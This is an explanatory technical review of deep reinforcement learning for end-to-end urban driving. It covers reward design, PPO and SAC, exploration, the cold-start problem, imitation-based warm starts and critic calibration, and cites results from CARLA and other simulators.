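# Safety of deep reinforcement learning for end-to-end urban driving: cold start, training cost and exploration without guarantees

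## How a car can learn to drive by trial and error

Deep reinforcement learning (RL) trains a neural network by letting it act, scoring the results and raising the probability of the actions that led to higher scores. For a car, the network is called a *policy*, and it turns what the car observes into a driving action or a short planned path. A policy trained this way can practise situations that no recording of human driving contains. But it has to make mistakes to learn, so most training takes place in simulators, although some researchers have trained policies on real cars.

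Engineers have traditionally divided automated driving among separate modules for finding the objects around the car, predicting their movement, planning a path and steering. End-to-end driving replaces these modules with one trained system. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any system whose training optimises the whole mapping from inputs to a driving action or plan, even if the network keeps an explicit internal map of lanes and objects. The inputs may be camera images, laser scans, the car's speed and a route instruction. The output is either steering and throttle or a series of waypoints that a conventional controller follows.

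City streets make this mapping hard to learn. A route of a kilometre or two can include signals, junctions, pedestrians, cyclists and parked vans that hide any of them. Often there is no single correct action. Guan and colleagues point out that a driver turning across oncoming traffic may wait, creep forward or go, depending on subtle cues. Other drivers also react to what the car does. If it creeps forward, an oncoming driver may brake or speed up, which changes the problem the car faces a second later.

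### Driving as a decision problem

Researchers describe this situation as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Its parts, which Li, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving*, set out in general form, are these in driving:

- The *state* sₜ is everything that matters in the scene at time t, including the pedestrian behind the van.
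- The *observation* oₜ is the part of the state that reaches the policy, such as a camera image and the car's speed.
- The *action* aₜ is a steering and throttle command or a planned path.
- The *transition* P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state. The reactions of other road users are part of it.
- The *reward* rₜ is a number that scores the step.
- The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

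One round of observing, acting and receiving a reward is an *environment step*. Training looks for the policy π with the highest expected return:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ] = E[ Σ γᵗrₜ ]

With γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. E is the average over the policy's random choices and everything the traffic might do, so a policy can have a high average return and still crash occasionally.

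The gap between state and observation matters in practice. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, trained policies to cross a busy roundabout in CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. Almost all the failures were collisions with the car in front. The researchers attributed these collisions to the input, a bird's-eye drawing that showed the speed of other cars only through fading traces of their past positions.

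### A concrete driving reward

Someone has to turn "drive well" into the number rₜ. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, use a formula with one source of positive reward:

rₜ = RCₜ × Πpₜ − T

RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completed during the step, so a whole route is worth at most 100 points. Πpₜ is the product of several soft penalty factors, each equal to 1 when the car drives properly:

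| Condition | Factor pₜ |
|---|---|
| Driving on the pavement or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre, outside junctions | falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking |
| Speeding | falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| On course to hit something within one second at constant speed | 0.5 |
| Breaking comfort limits on acceleration, jerk and turning | falls from 1 to 0.5 as the car breaks more of the six limits |

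If the car covers one metre of a one-kilometre route in a step, it earns 0.1 points. If it is 4 km/h over the speed limit, it earns 0.05 instead, and if it is also on course for a collision, it earns 0.025.

Six serious infractions end the episode: hitting anything, leaving the road, running a red light, crossing a stop sign without halting, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and failing to move for more than 90 seconds. The extra penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. Most of the punishment comes from the reward the car can no longer collect. A car that crashes 40% of the way along the route loses 1 point directly and forfeits up to 60 more. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small because a large penalty would punish a beginner for starting to drive at all.

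Many earlier rewards were sums of separate terms, so gains on one term could outweigh a serious penalty on another. Chen and colleagues added a speed term, which peaked at 5 per step, to a collision penalty of 10, so three steps at the best speed outweighed a collision. Another additive reward favoured driving at a target speed, which was zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies trained on it sometimes learned to sit through green lights and receive the reward for standing still at the next red.

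### One training cycle

*CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example of the whole loop with a camera as the main input. It starts from a network that has learned to copy expert driving from about 3.1 million samples, and uses RL to learn corrections to that network's plans. A cycle runs as follows.

1. CARLA renders a camera image. The network receives it together with the car's speed, the navigation target and a short text prompt, and predicts a path and a speed.
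2. A small added network produces a probability distribution over corrections: a sideways shift at each of four points ahead and a change of speed. The program draws one correction at random from this distribution.
3. A fixed controller converts the corrected waypoints into steering, throttle and brake.
4. CARLA moves the car and the traffic forward and returns the next image, a reward close to the one above, and a signal if the episode has ended.
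5. After 16,384 such steps, gathered from 64 simulators running in parallel, the learning algorithm adjusts the added network so that corrections that turned out well become more probable. Collection then starts again with the new policy.

Shi and colleagues ran this for 100 million steps, or roughly 6,100 rounds. They kept the large image and language network frozen, so RL changed how the car used its visual features but not the features themselves.

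### The critic, and two ways of using experience

Step 5 hides a difficulty. If the car crashes after 300 steps, which of the 300 actions was at fault? Most current methods answer with a second network, the *critic*, which estimates the return to expect from a given state. Writing V for this estimate, the *advantage* of an action is

Aₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Suppose the critic predicts 40 more points as the car nears a junction. The car enters too fast, earns 0.1 and lands in a state worth 30. Ignoring the discount, the advantage is −9.9, so the update makes that action less likely even if no crash followed. The critic is trained on the same numbers. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes a basic version in which training shrinks the squared gap between V(sₜ) and the target, rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁). The target includes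 the critic's own estimate of the next state's value, so an untrained critic learns partly from unreliable estimates.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm in both *CaRL* and *CLEAR*, uses these advantages with a limit on how far one update can go. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

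min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A )

where clip holds ρ between the two bounds and ε is typically 0.2. If the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time, the formula gives no further credit for raising that beyond 12%. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour earned 0 and the best result 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the clip and −0.39 without it. The clip steadies learning. It puts no limit on where the car goes.

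PPO is an *on-policy* method: it collects driving data with the current policy, makes a few passes over it and then discards it. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) identifies this need for fresh data as one reason deep RL needs so much training data. *Off-policy* methods store past steps in a *replay buffer* and learn from them many times. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced one such method, Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), which trains a critic Q(s, a) to score an action in a state and then shifts the policy's output in the direction that raises the score. Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), the method of Haarnoja and colleagues, also reuses old data but keeps the policy random.

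Reusing past experience can make training less stable. When Lillicrap and colleagues tried DDPG on the racing game Torcs, some training runs produced a policy that could complete a circuit, but others with the same settings never produced a sensible one. According to Li and colleagues, PPO and SAC have since become the dominant choices in research on RL for driving.

### How exploration works

A program that always took its policy's current action would never learn whether another was better. DDPG outputs a single action, so the program adds noise to it: aₜ = μ(sₜ) + noise, where μ is the policy. Lillicrap and colleagues used noise that drifts slowly from step to step. Because a car has inertia, independent jolts to the wheel every tenth of a second would mostly cancel out, whereas a drift to the left lasts long enough to reveal its effect. Chen and colleagues applied a similar idea to TD3,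 a successor of DDPG. They gave acceleration five times as much noise as steering and reduced both over the first 100,000 steps, with periodic increases.

PPO and SAC need no added noise because their policies output a probability distribution over actions and sample from it. SAC also rewards randomness by maximising the sum of rₜ + αH, where rₜ is the reward at time t, H is the entropy (spread) of the policy's action distribution in that state, and α sets the weight of H.

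Chen and colleagues tested each trained policy 50 times at the roundabout in dense traffic. SAC reached the goal in 58% of attempts. TD3 and a method limited to a fixed set of actions never reached it, although both entered the roundabout at least 80% of the time. The researchers credit SAC's adaptive exploration, which is plausible, but they compared the methods at only one roundabout, and the methods also differed in other ways. They also ran DDPG directly on front-camera images with no other traffic. That policy kept turning right until it left the lane, and training never corrected this.

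### Imitation and its compounding errors

The main alternative to RL is *imitation learning*, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded human or expert driving. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, minimises the difference between the policy's output and the recorded one. This training is *open-loop* because the next image comes from the recording, regardless of the policy's output. On the road or in a reactive simulator, the policy's actions determine the next image, so the loop is *closed*.

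*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) gives the standard explanation of how small errors compound. After one mistake, the learner may meet observations quite unlike those in the expert's demonstrations, and it errs again. If a policy errs with probability 0.001 on each step in familiar territory and always recovers at once, it makes one bad step on average in a 1,000-step drive. If it never recovers, it spends about 370 of those steps off course on average. More recordings lower the error rate, but careful drivers seldom drift towards the kerb, so their recordings contain few examples of how to get back. In DAgger, the remedy proposed in the 2010 paper, the learner drives and an expert labels the states it reaches. In simulation, that expert can be a privileged teacher, a policy that works from exact positions instead of images.

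RL attracts researchers because it trains in closed loop from the outset. Shi and colleagues tested their policy on longest6 v2, a CARLA benchmark of 36 routes, each one to two kilometres long with between 5 and 21 staged hazards. After imitation alone, their network succeeded on none of the routes. After RL it succeeded on 25%, and the average share of each route it covered rose from 21% to 47%. The gain is large, but the policy still failed on three routes in four, and the benchmark permits training in the same simulated towns used for testing.

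Imitation sometimes comes close to RL. On the same benchmark, Jaeger and colleagues compared policies that use exact positions instead of camera images. The best imitation policy came within 2 points of their own RL policy, which scored 64 out of 100, while a hand-written set of rules scored 73. The rules had an advantage because they used information about coming hazards that no perception system supplies.

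### The test beds

Results in this field depend heavily on where researchers obtain them, and five test beds recur:

- **CARLA** simulates towns, traffic, weather and sensors in a game engine and responds to everything the car does.
- **MetaDrive** is a lighter simulator that assembles road layouts from building blocks, so that a policy can train on many different maps.
- **nuPlan** rebuilds 15-second scenes from real recorded drives, with other vehicles that either repeat the recording or follow a simple car-following rule.
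- **NAVSIM** scores planned paths on real sensor recordings, without letting other road users react.
- **HUGSIM** reconstructs real streets as photorealistic images and redraws them as the car moves, which makes closed-loop tests from camera input possible.

It matters whether simulated traffic replays a recording or reacts to the car. When Jaeger and colleagues replayed the human driver's own path in nuPlan, it scored 93.5 out of 100 among vehicles that repeated the recording but 80.3 among vehicles that reacted, because the path no longer fitted the traffic.

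### Three linked problems

Trial and error in city traffic raises three difficulties: the *cold start*, the amount of training required, and exploration without guarantees. At the start, an untrained policy drives badly, an untrained critic gives it no useful feedback, and the policy learns little from its early experience. *CaRL* used 300 million training steps in CARLA at ten steps a second, close to a year of continuous driving, even though its policy did not have to interpret images. *DriveZero* (2026) argues that closed-loop RL suits learning to drive, but that a camera-only policy is poorly suited to large-scale exploration.

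The third problem is that none of the methods described so far makes the trials themselves safe. The reward reflects a collision only after it has happened. Haarnoja and colleagues prove that an idealised form of SAC converges to the best policy available to it, but they can run that form exactly only on problems small enough to write out as a table. Their proof also covers only the final policy and puts no bound on accidents during training. Protection during training requires an additional mechanism, such as a safety filter that checks each action before the car carries it out.

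These problems make one another worse. The expected number of unsafe events in training is the sum of each step's chance of being unsafe. A run of 300 million steps with an average chance of one in a million would contain about 300 unsafe events. A cold start raises the chance per step early on and adds steps to the run. Crashes also end episodes, so a policy that crashes at the first junction gets no practice at the second, which also prolongs training. Reducing exploration noise makes each step safer, but the policy discovers better driving more slowly and needs more steps to reach the same standard.

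## Why an untrained driving policy learns so little at first

In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of that name, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) made an early comparison of RL and imitation learning in city traffic. They trained one camera-based network to imitate about 14 hours of recorded driving, most of it by an automated driver with access to exact positions. They trained another by RL for 10 million environment steps, or about 12 days of driving at ten steps a second. The table gives the percentage of test drives in which each network reached its destination in time.

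| Task | Imitation, training town | RL, training town | Imitation, new town | RL, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road, no traffic | 95 | 89 | 97 | 74 |
| One turn, no traffic | 89 | 34 | 59 | 12 |
| Longer route, no traffic | 86 | 14 | 40 | 3 |
| Longer route with traffic | 83 | 7 | 38 | 2 |

The RL network trained on about twenty times as much driving as the imitation network. It nearly matched the imitation network on a straight, empty road in the training town, but it failed most drives with a single turn. In traffic in the same town, it hit another car every 0.58 km on average, compared with every 3.26 km for the imitation network.

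The network received feedback at every step, so lack of feedback does not explain this result. The reward gave 1 point for each metre of progress towards the destination and took away up to 2 points for moving onto the pavement. The algorithm also worked in a simulated maze, where it scored a respectable 65 out of 100 after the same number of steps. Dosovitskiy and colleagues suggested that the simulator was too slow for them to search properly for good training settings, and that driving adds vehicle dynamics and cluttered images to the problem. They also noted that the imitation network had trained on artificially varied images and the RL network had not. One experiment with so many differences cannot separate these causes, but later work has isolated several of them.

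### Random actions seldom add up to a manoeuvre

A turn at a junction takes perhaps three seconds, or 30 steps. Suppose the turn needs at least 25 steps to the left, and an untrained policy steers left or right with equal probability, independently at each step. It has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of steering left often enough, and it must also keep a suitable speed throughout. More generally, the combined effect of n independent random steering inputs grows with √n, while that of n inputs in the same direction grows with n. Over 30 steps, steering consistently in one direction has five or six times the effect of steering at random.

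This is why Lillicrap and colleagues added slowly drifting noise to DDPG. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a related method for a different purpose. While recording data for their imitation network, they started a push on the steering wheel with 10% probability each second. Each push rose and faded over half a second to two seconds, so the recordings contained gradual drifts and the expert's corrections.

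Exploration noise that drifts over time steers the car in one direction for longer, but it doesn't depend on the road layout. It is as likely to steer the car towards the kerb as into the turn, and reaching the kerb usually ends the episode.

### Crashes cut the practice short

Suppose an untrained policy has a 5% chance at each step of making an error that ends the episode. It would reach a junction 100 steps away with probability 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, which is roughly once every 170 episodes. The average episode would last 20 steps, or two seconds. In a million training steps, the car would reach the junction only about 300 times, and nearly all its other experience would come from the first few metres of road.

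If the policy cuts the error rate to 1% per step, it reaches the junction in 37% of episodes, about 60 times as often. Progress can therefore be very slow at first and then speed up, because each improvement in lane keeping lets the policy reach more of the route. Short episodes also waste computing time on resets. Jaeger and colleagues report that the standard software for CARLA's newer benchmark could take up to 60 seconds to reset after an episode, and they rewrote much of it before training.

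The problem is worse if the only reward comes at the destination, because 169 out of 170 episodes in the example then return zero. Even the successful episode is hard to learn from. With the one-step advantage formula and a critic that still predicts zero everywhere, the advantage is zero for every action except the last. The critic's predictions then have to be updated backwards along the route, one state at a time. A method that sums rewards over the whole episode credits all 100 actions at once, including those that did not help. Jaeger and colleagues chose PPO partly because it sums rewards in this way. They suspect that SAC, which relies on one-step estimates, would struggle with their reward, but did not test this.

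Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, measured how much denser feedback can help. They rewarded a camera-based policy for driving close to a target speed. In one version, the target fell towards zero as the car approached a red light or an obstacle. In the other, it stayed at 40 km/h, so the only feedback on a mistake was the end of the episode and a reward of −1. With the adaptive target, the policy passed about 98% of traffic lights without an infraction and about 82% of pedestrians without a collision, compared with 31% and 42% with the constant target. The lights were green a quarter of the time, so 31% is close to what a policy would achieve by ignoring them.

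The adaptive target works because it contains a rule for when to brake, but the policy also learns any faults in that rule. Delavari and colleagues call sparse or poorly shaped rewards a pervasive limitation of the field, and note that most experiments compare only a few hand-made variants.

Another approach keeps the sparse reward but moves the destination closer. In *Goal-constrained Sparse Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Driving*, Agarwal, de Beaucorps and de Charette (2021) gave their policy a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise. The first goal was one metre away. The program moved the goal a metre further away after each success and a metre closer after each failure, until the car could drive 100 metres. Closer goals help because the car has fewer chances to fail before reaching them. If it has a 5% chance of error at each step and any error ends the episode,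 it reaches a goal ten steps away in about 60% of episodes.

On roads it had not seen in training, the resulting system reached goals 100 metres away in 82% of attempts and 300 metres away in 41%. When the researchers removed the step back after a failure, success at 100 metres fell to 2%. It fell to zero when they gave every episode the same length, instead of allowing less time for nearer goals. Success therefore depends heavily on the details of the *curriculum*, the sequence of increasingly difficult tasks. The test was easy, since the car drove at about 10 km/h on streets with no other road users and used separate policies for going straight, turning left and turning right.

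Curricula have since been extended to driving in traffic. *LearningFlow* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to choose the next training stage from a set that varies traffic density and the behaviour of surrounding vehicles. Other language models rewrite the reward as training proceeds. Peng and colleagues report better sample efficiency in CARLA, but their policy receives the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, so it does not have to learn perception.

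### Learning to see from a single number

A policy that drives from camera images needs an *encoder*, the part of the network that turns pixels into more useful features. Toromanoff and colleagues fed theirs four consecutive colour images of 288 by 288 pixels, close to a million numbers per step. The reward is one number per step, and it depends on details such as the colour of a traffic light, which may fill only a few pixels that the network has to learn to pick out. The team concluded that the reward was too weak a signal to train the whole network.

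They train the network in two stages. The encoder first learns, by supervised training, to predict facts about the scene called *affordances*. These include the state of the traffic light, the distance to the centre of the lane, and a label for each region of the image, such as road, pavement or moving obstacle. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train only the later layers by RL. They call the method *implicit affordances* because these layers receive the encoder's internal features rather than its explicit predictions.

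The researchers tested the method on routes with ten junctions each in a simulated American-style town. A policy with the pretrained encoder crossed 62% of the junctions after 20 million steps. Three networks that learned everything from the reward, including a small one with low-resolution images, crossed fewer than 10%. The researchers stopped those runs after 10 million steps because they were clearly behind, so the comparison does not rule out that these networks would have improved later. A policy with a frozen encoder and random encoder weights crossed no junctions. Removing the traffic-light label from the first stage reduced the share of lights that the policy passed correctly from 98% to 80%.

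The policy won the camera-only track of the 2019 CARLA challenge. In the training town of the original CARLA benchmark, on a later version of the simulator, it completed every drive in traffic, compared with 7% for the 2017 RL network. It did not copy an expert's actions, but its encoder was trained on images collected by CARLA's autopilot and labelled by the simulator. Because the autopilot always kept to the middle of the lane, the researchers also had to shift the camera sideways and rotate it. Otherwise the encoder worked poorly whenever the exploring policy strayed from the middle.

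A frozen encoder has another drawback: if its features leave out something that matters for driving, RL cannot put it back. Coelho, Oliveira and Santos (2023), in *RLAD*, therefore trained the encoder and the policy together. They made three main changes to keep this stable:

- They used an encoder of about 1 million parameters, compared with some 25 million in encoders common in driving research.
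- They added layers that randomly mix neighbouring features, which smooths the training signal and keeps the encoder from fitting noise.
- They gave the encoder the extra task of classifying the traffic light as red, green or absent, because the policy had failed to connect the colour with the penalty.

After a million steps, RLAD completed 62% of routes without a collision in regular traffic in a new town, against 42% for the best of four general methods for RL from images. In dense traffic, the figures were 32% and 10%. Removing either the mixing layers or the traffic-light task cut RLAD's average return by a third. RLAD still ran about five red lights per kilometre, and Coelho and colleagues acknowledge that methods with separately trained encoders drove better, so their result shows only that joint training is possible.

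The form of the input can delay learning even when the reward does not have to train the encoder. *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (Agarwal, Arora and Schneider, 2021) compared policies that received the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead as plain numbers with one that had to infer them from compressed features of a bird's-eye image. The policies given the numbers learned to drive in traffic from scratch. The image-based policy began to improve noticeably only after 12 million steps, more than the entire training run of the 2017 baseline.

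### When standing still pays best

A policy can also stop exploring because driving, at its current skill, loses points on average. In the reward of Jaeger and colleagues from the previous section, each metre of a one-kilometre route is worth 0.1 points. An untrained policy that covers a metre per step and has a 5% chance of crashing at each step earns about 2 points before it crashes. Their crash penalty is 1 point, so the policy still gains 1 point in an average attempt. If the penalty were 10, it would lose 8 points on average and would do better to stay parked, which scores 0.

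The update then makes acceleration less likely, because crashes tend to follow it. Once the car stands still, it no longer crashes, but it also collects no driving experience that could correct the estimate. The policy is stuck in a *local optimum*, where small changes make the result worse, although a very different policy would do far better. For the same reason, Jaeger and colleagues never let the comfort penalty reduce the reward to zero. A beginner cannot drive smoothly, so it would otherwise earn nothing for moving.

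They also measured this trap under a popular reward that adds separate terms for speed, lane position and direction. The figures are average scores out of 100 on longest6 v2 for two *mini-batch sizes*, meaning the number of steps the algorithm averages over each time it adjusts the network.

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of speed, position and direction terms | 34 | 2 |
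| Route completion with penalties | 21 | 38 |

With the summed reward and the larger mini-batch, the policy did not drive on many routes. A stationary car in the middle of its lane earns the full reward for position and direction and loses only the reward for speed. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches remove random variation that would otherwise help the policy move away from this behavior. This explanation is a hypothesis, but the drop from 34 to 2 is far larger than the variation between their training runs.

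The choice of algorithm can also lead a policy to stand still. A DDPG-based method that Coelho and colleagues compared with RLAD settled on standing still in many situations and became blocked 22 times per kilometre.

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, met the problem while training Roach, a policy that sees an exact bird's-eye drawing of the scene and later served as a teacher for camera-based policies. Standard PPO learned to stay still. It already included an entropy term like SAC's, but that term pushes equally in all directions at all times. Zhang and colleagues added a term that uses the way an episode ended to suggest what the policy should have tried. For step k of an episode that ended with event z, they add this to the loss that training minimises:

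L_exp = λ · KL( π(· | oₖ) ‖ p_z ) in the last 100 steps, and 0 before that

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. λ sets the strength of the term, and p_z is a fixed distribution that the researchers chose for each kind of event. On a scale from −1 (full brake or full left) to 1 (full throttle or full right), the choices are:

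| Event that ended the episode | Control | Distribution p_z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, red light or stop sign | Acceleration | Beta(1, 2.5) | −0.43 |
| Car blocked | Acceleration | Beta(2.5, 1) | +0.43 |
| Car left the route | Steering | Uniform | 0 |

If the car hits something, the term shifts the policy towards braking in the situations of the last ten seconds. If the car has been standing in the road for no reason, the term shifts the policy towards the throttle, which counteracts the standing-still optimum. The term applies only to episodes that end badly, so its influence fades as the policy improves. It can't prevent the first collision because it only changes what the policy tries afterwards.

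Zhang and colleagues also replaced the Gaussian distribution from which PPO commonly draws actions. Gaussian values can exceed the limits of the wheel and pedals, so the program has to cut them off. The Beta distribution they used instead stays within the limits. With the exploration term alone, training succeeded, but slowly and with large differences between runs. The Beta distribution alone helped more, but one run still collapsed. With both, all three runs learned steadily over 10 million steps.

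The finished policies had much closer scores. On 76 test routes, the best policy trained with both changes scored 85 out of 100, compared with 86 for the best with the Beta distribution alone and 83 for the best with the exploration term alone. These scores come from the best saved network of each type, so they exclude the collapsed run. The exploration term made training more likely to succeed but did not produce a better driver. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the routes had no staged hazards, so the experiment does not show whether the term helps in harder traffic.

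### The cold start in 2025 and 2026

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer*, identify the cold start as the main obstacle to training a camera-based planner from rewards alone. Their system, ZTRS, does not sample actions at random. For each recorded camera image, a program scores 16,384 possible four-second paths by fixed rules for safety, progress and comfort. Training then follows the direction

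g = Σₐ Ψ(s, a) ∇π(a | s)

where Ψ is the normalised score of path a in situation s, and ∇π is the change in the network's weights that makes the path more probable. Ordinary policy-gradient methods estimate this sum from a few sampled paths. If 1% of the paths are good, a random sample of eight contains none of them 92% of the time. ZTRS evaluates every path, so it cannot miss them. Each path also covers a complete manoeuvre, which removes the problem of independent jolts to the wheel.

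Under this exhaustive rule, ZTRS scored well from the first passes through the data and remained steady during early training. Of two sampling methods that chose from the same paths, REINFORCE, the basic one, was weaker, and GRPO, which compares a small group of samples with one another, performed poorly and fluctuated. In two full training runs each, from different random starting points, REINFORCE reached 75.0 and 72.6 out of 100 on the standard NAVSIM test, and the exhaustive rule reached 85.3 and 85.5.

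This is unusually direct evidence that poor sampling causes part of the cold start. But ZTRS also avoids the other difficulties by training in open loop, where a bad path cannot end an episode. The method also depends partly on human driving, because the researchers obtained the 16,384 paths by grouping recorded drives. In closed-loop tests on HUGSIM, the planner completed about 42% of the route on average.

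Of the older remedies, the pretrained encoder has lasted best. CLEAR keeps its large image and language network frozen during RL, much as Toromanoff and colleagues did in 2019. ZTRS starts from an encoder pretrained on other vision tasks but fine-tunes all of it, which may be feasible because each image provides thousands of scores instead of one. Drifting noise matters less now that PPO, which needs no added noise, has displaced DDPG.

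A reward can, in some cases, train an image encoder from scratch. *Pictura* (2026) describes a policy that learned directly from rendered camera views with plain PPO. It trained through self-play, in which copies of the same policy control the vehicles in the scene, and its performance came close to that of similar policies with access to exact positions. This was possible because the renderer was fast enough to produce each vehicle's view in large-scale training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a similar approach with a simulator that draws vehicles and pedestrians as boxes, lane markings as thin strips and traffic lights as small spheres. Such images contain few of the clouds and building details that, according to Coelho and colleagues, make driving scenes so hard to learn from. They also look unlike real camera images, and *Pictura* leaves that gap to later work.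 Developers who need realistic images from the start more often avoid the cold start by first training the policy on human driving.

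## Starting from human driving instead of from nothing

A policy that has learned to copy human driving can keep its lane and take a corner on its first trial. Starting RL from such a policy is called a warm start, and it shortens the phase in which the car crashes within seconds. The critic still has a cold start, because imitation trains only the policy.

### Imitate, attach a critic, continue

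The procedure has three steps:

1. Train the policy by imitation on recorded driving.
2. Attach a critic. It normally starts with random weights, because recordings contain actions but no estimates of future reward.
3. Let the policy drive in a simulator with some exploration, and update both networks from the rewards.

In *CIRL* (2018), Liang, Wang and colleagues tried this on the CARLA tasks at which RL from scratch had failed a year earlier. They trained a network on 14 hours of driving, used its weights to initialize the DDPG policy, and continued training with DDPG for 300,000 steps, compared with 10 million for the earlier RL network. The table gives the percentage of drives that reached the destination in time.

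| Task | Imitation | RL from scratch | Warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One turn, training town | 89 | 34 | 97 |
| One turn, new town | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| Longer route with traffic, training town | 83 | 7 | 82 |
| Longer route with traffic, new town | 38 | 2 | 41 |
| Longer route with traffic, new town and weather | 42 | 4 | 62 |

The warm-started agent did much better than RL from scratch, but the warm start does not explain the whole gap, because Liang and colleagues also used a different algorithm and added a penalty for steering against the navigation command. RL improved on imitation most on single turns and in the least familiar conditions, and did not improve on it in traffic in the training town.

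Further runs suggest that the starting weights accounted for most of the policy's performance. Keeping the recorded drives in the replay buffer made no noticeable difference, and extending the run to 500,000 steps did not significantly improve performance in unseen conditions. When the team put the recordings in the buffer but started the policy from random weights, it still drove badly after several days of simulation.

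### Why good driving can get worse first

Suppose the random weights of a new DDPG critic happen to give higher scores to steering further left. The update then pushes a competent policy to the left, regardless of the road. The car drifts into positions that the recordings never covered, where the imitated skill is weakest. PPO has a related problem, because without a useful critic it also credits actions that did not help.

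*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect on simulated walking robots. In two of the environments, the return fell below the expert's level during the first 200,000 of a million fine-tuning steps. The paper tests pretraining the critic along with the policy as a remedy.

Many teams instead freeze the policy while the critic learns. *ADEPT* (2026), a recipe for robot hands, does this for the first 20 rounds of training and keeps exploration narrow, so that the critic learns about the behaviour it will have to evaluate. Afterwards the policy learns at a hundredth of its earlier rate, and PPO's clip shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05. If the old policy chose a good action 10% of the time, PPO's objective now stops rewarding increases beyond 10.5% in one update, compared with 12% before. Liang and colleagues protected their policy more simply, by setting its learning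 rate to a hundredth of the critic's.

The policy may not need to stay frozen while the critic warms up. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds a new critic to a pretrained policy and warms up the critic for only 0.5% of the training steps. Letting the critic influence the policy during this warm-up generally improved later results, most clearly on the harder block-handling tasks. However, the policy was also trained with an imitation loss, which probably limited the harm a poor critic could do. A robot that drops a block can also try again without serious harm, so the result is weak support for doing the same with a car.

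### Putting the critic on the right scale

Another option is to train the critic on the recordings before the policy drives. This is *offline RL*, and it requires computing a reward for every recorded step. Its main difficulty is that the recordings don't show the results of actions the drivers never took. The critic has to estimate the values of those actions, and the policy will favour any action whose estimate is too high.

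Conservative Q-learning (CQL) counters this by making the guesses pessimistic. It trains the critic to minimise

α( E_π[Q(s, a)] − E_D[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E_D[ (Q(s, a) − y)² ]

where E_π averages over actions that the current policy would choose, E_D averages over recorded actions, and y is the usual target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The first bracket lowers the scores of the policy's own choices and raises those of recorded ones. The weight α sets how strongly it does so.

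*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) found that this pessimism can ruin the warm start. For example, the pretrained policy might really earn 60 points at a junction where the critic predicts 10. If the car tries a worse manoeuvre while exploring and earns 30, that looks like a large improvement on 10, so the policy moves towards the worse manoeuvre. It recovers only once the critic's values have risen to a realistic level. On a robot picking task, the success rate recovered at the same time as these values rose.

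Their remedy is to require the critic to be *calibrated* against a reference policy μ, meaning that in every recorded state

E_π[Q(s, a)] ≥ V^μ(s)

Here V^μ(s) is the return that μ really earns from state s. The simplest choice for μ is whoever produced the recordings, because their return can be read off by adding up the rewards that followed. Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL) then changes one term of the CQL bracket:

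E_π[ max( Q(s, a), V^μ(s) ) ] − E_D[Q(s, a)]

Once Q falls below V^μ, the maximum no longer depends on Q, and training stops pushing Q down. If the recorded drivers earned 50 points on average from the junction, the critic's value settles near 50 or above, so the manoeuvre worth 30 no longer looks attractive.

Across 11 robot-arm, robot-hand and maze tasks, fine-tuning raised Cal-QL's average score from 44 to 90 out of 100 and CQL's from 42 to 71. SAC trained from scratch averaged 4. On one task, turning a pen in a robot hand, CQL fell from 55 to 13 while Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. None of the tasks involved driving, but one finding carries over fairly naturally. Calibration mattered most when the recordings covered a narrow range of behaviour, as recordings of careful human driving do, and made little difference when they were varied.

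The paper also proves a bound on *regret*, the total return lost over K episodes compared with the best possible policy. It splits the regret into two sums:

Σₖ [ V*(s₀) − maxₐ Qₖ(s₀, a) ] + Σₖ [ maxₐ Qₖ(s₀, a) − V^πₖ(s₀) ]

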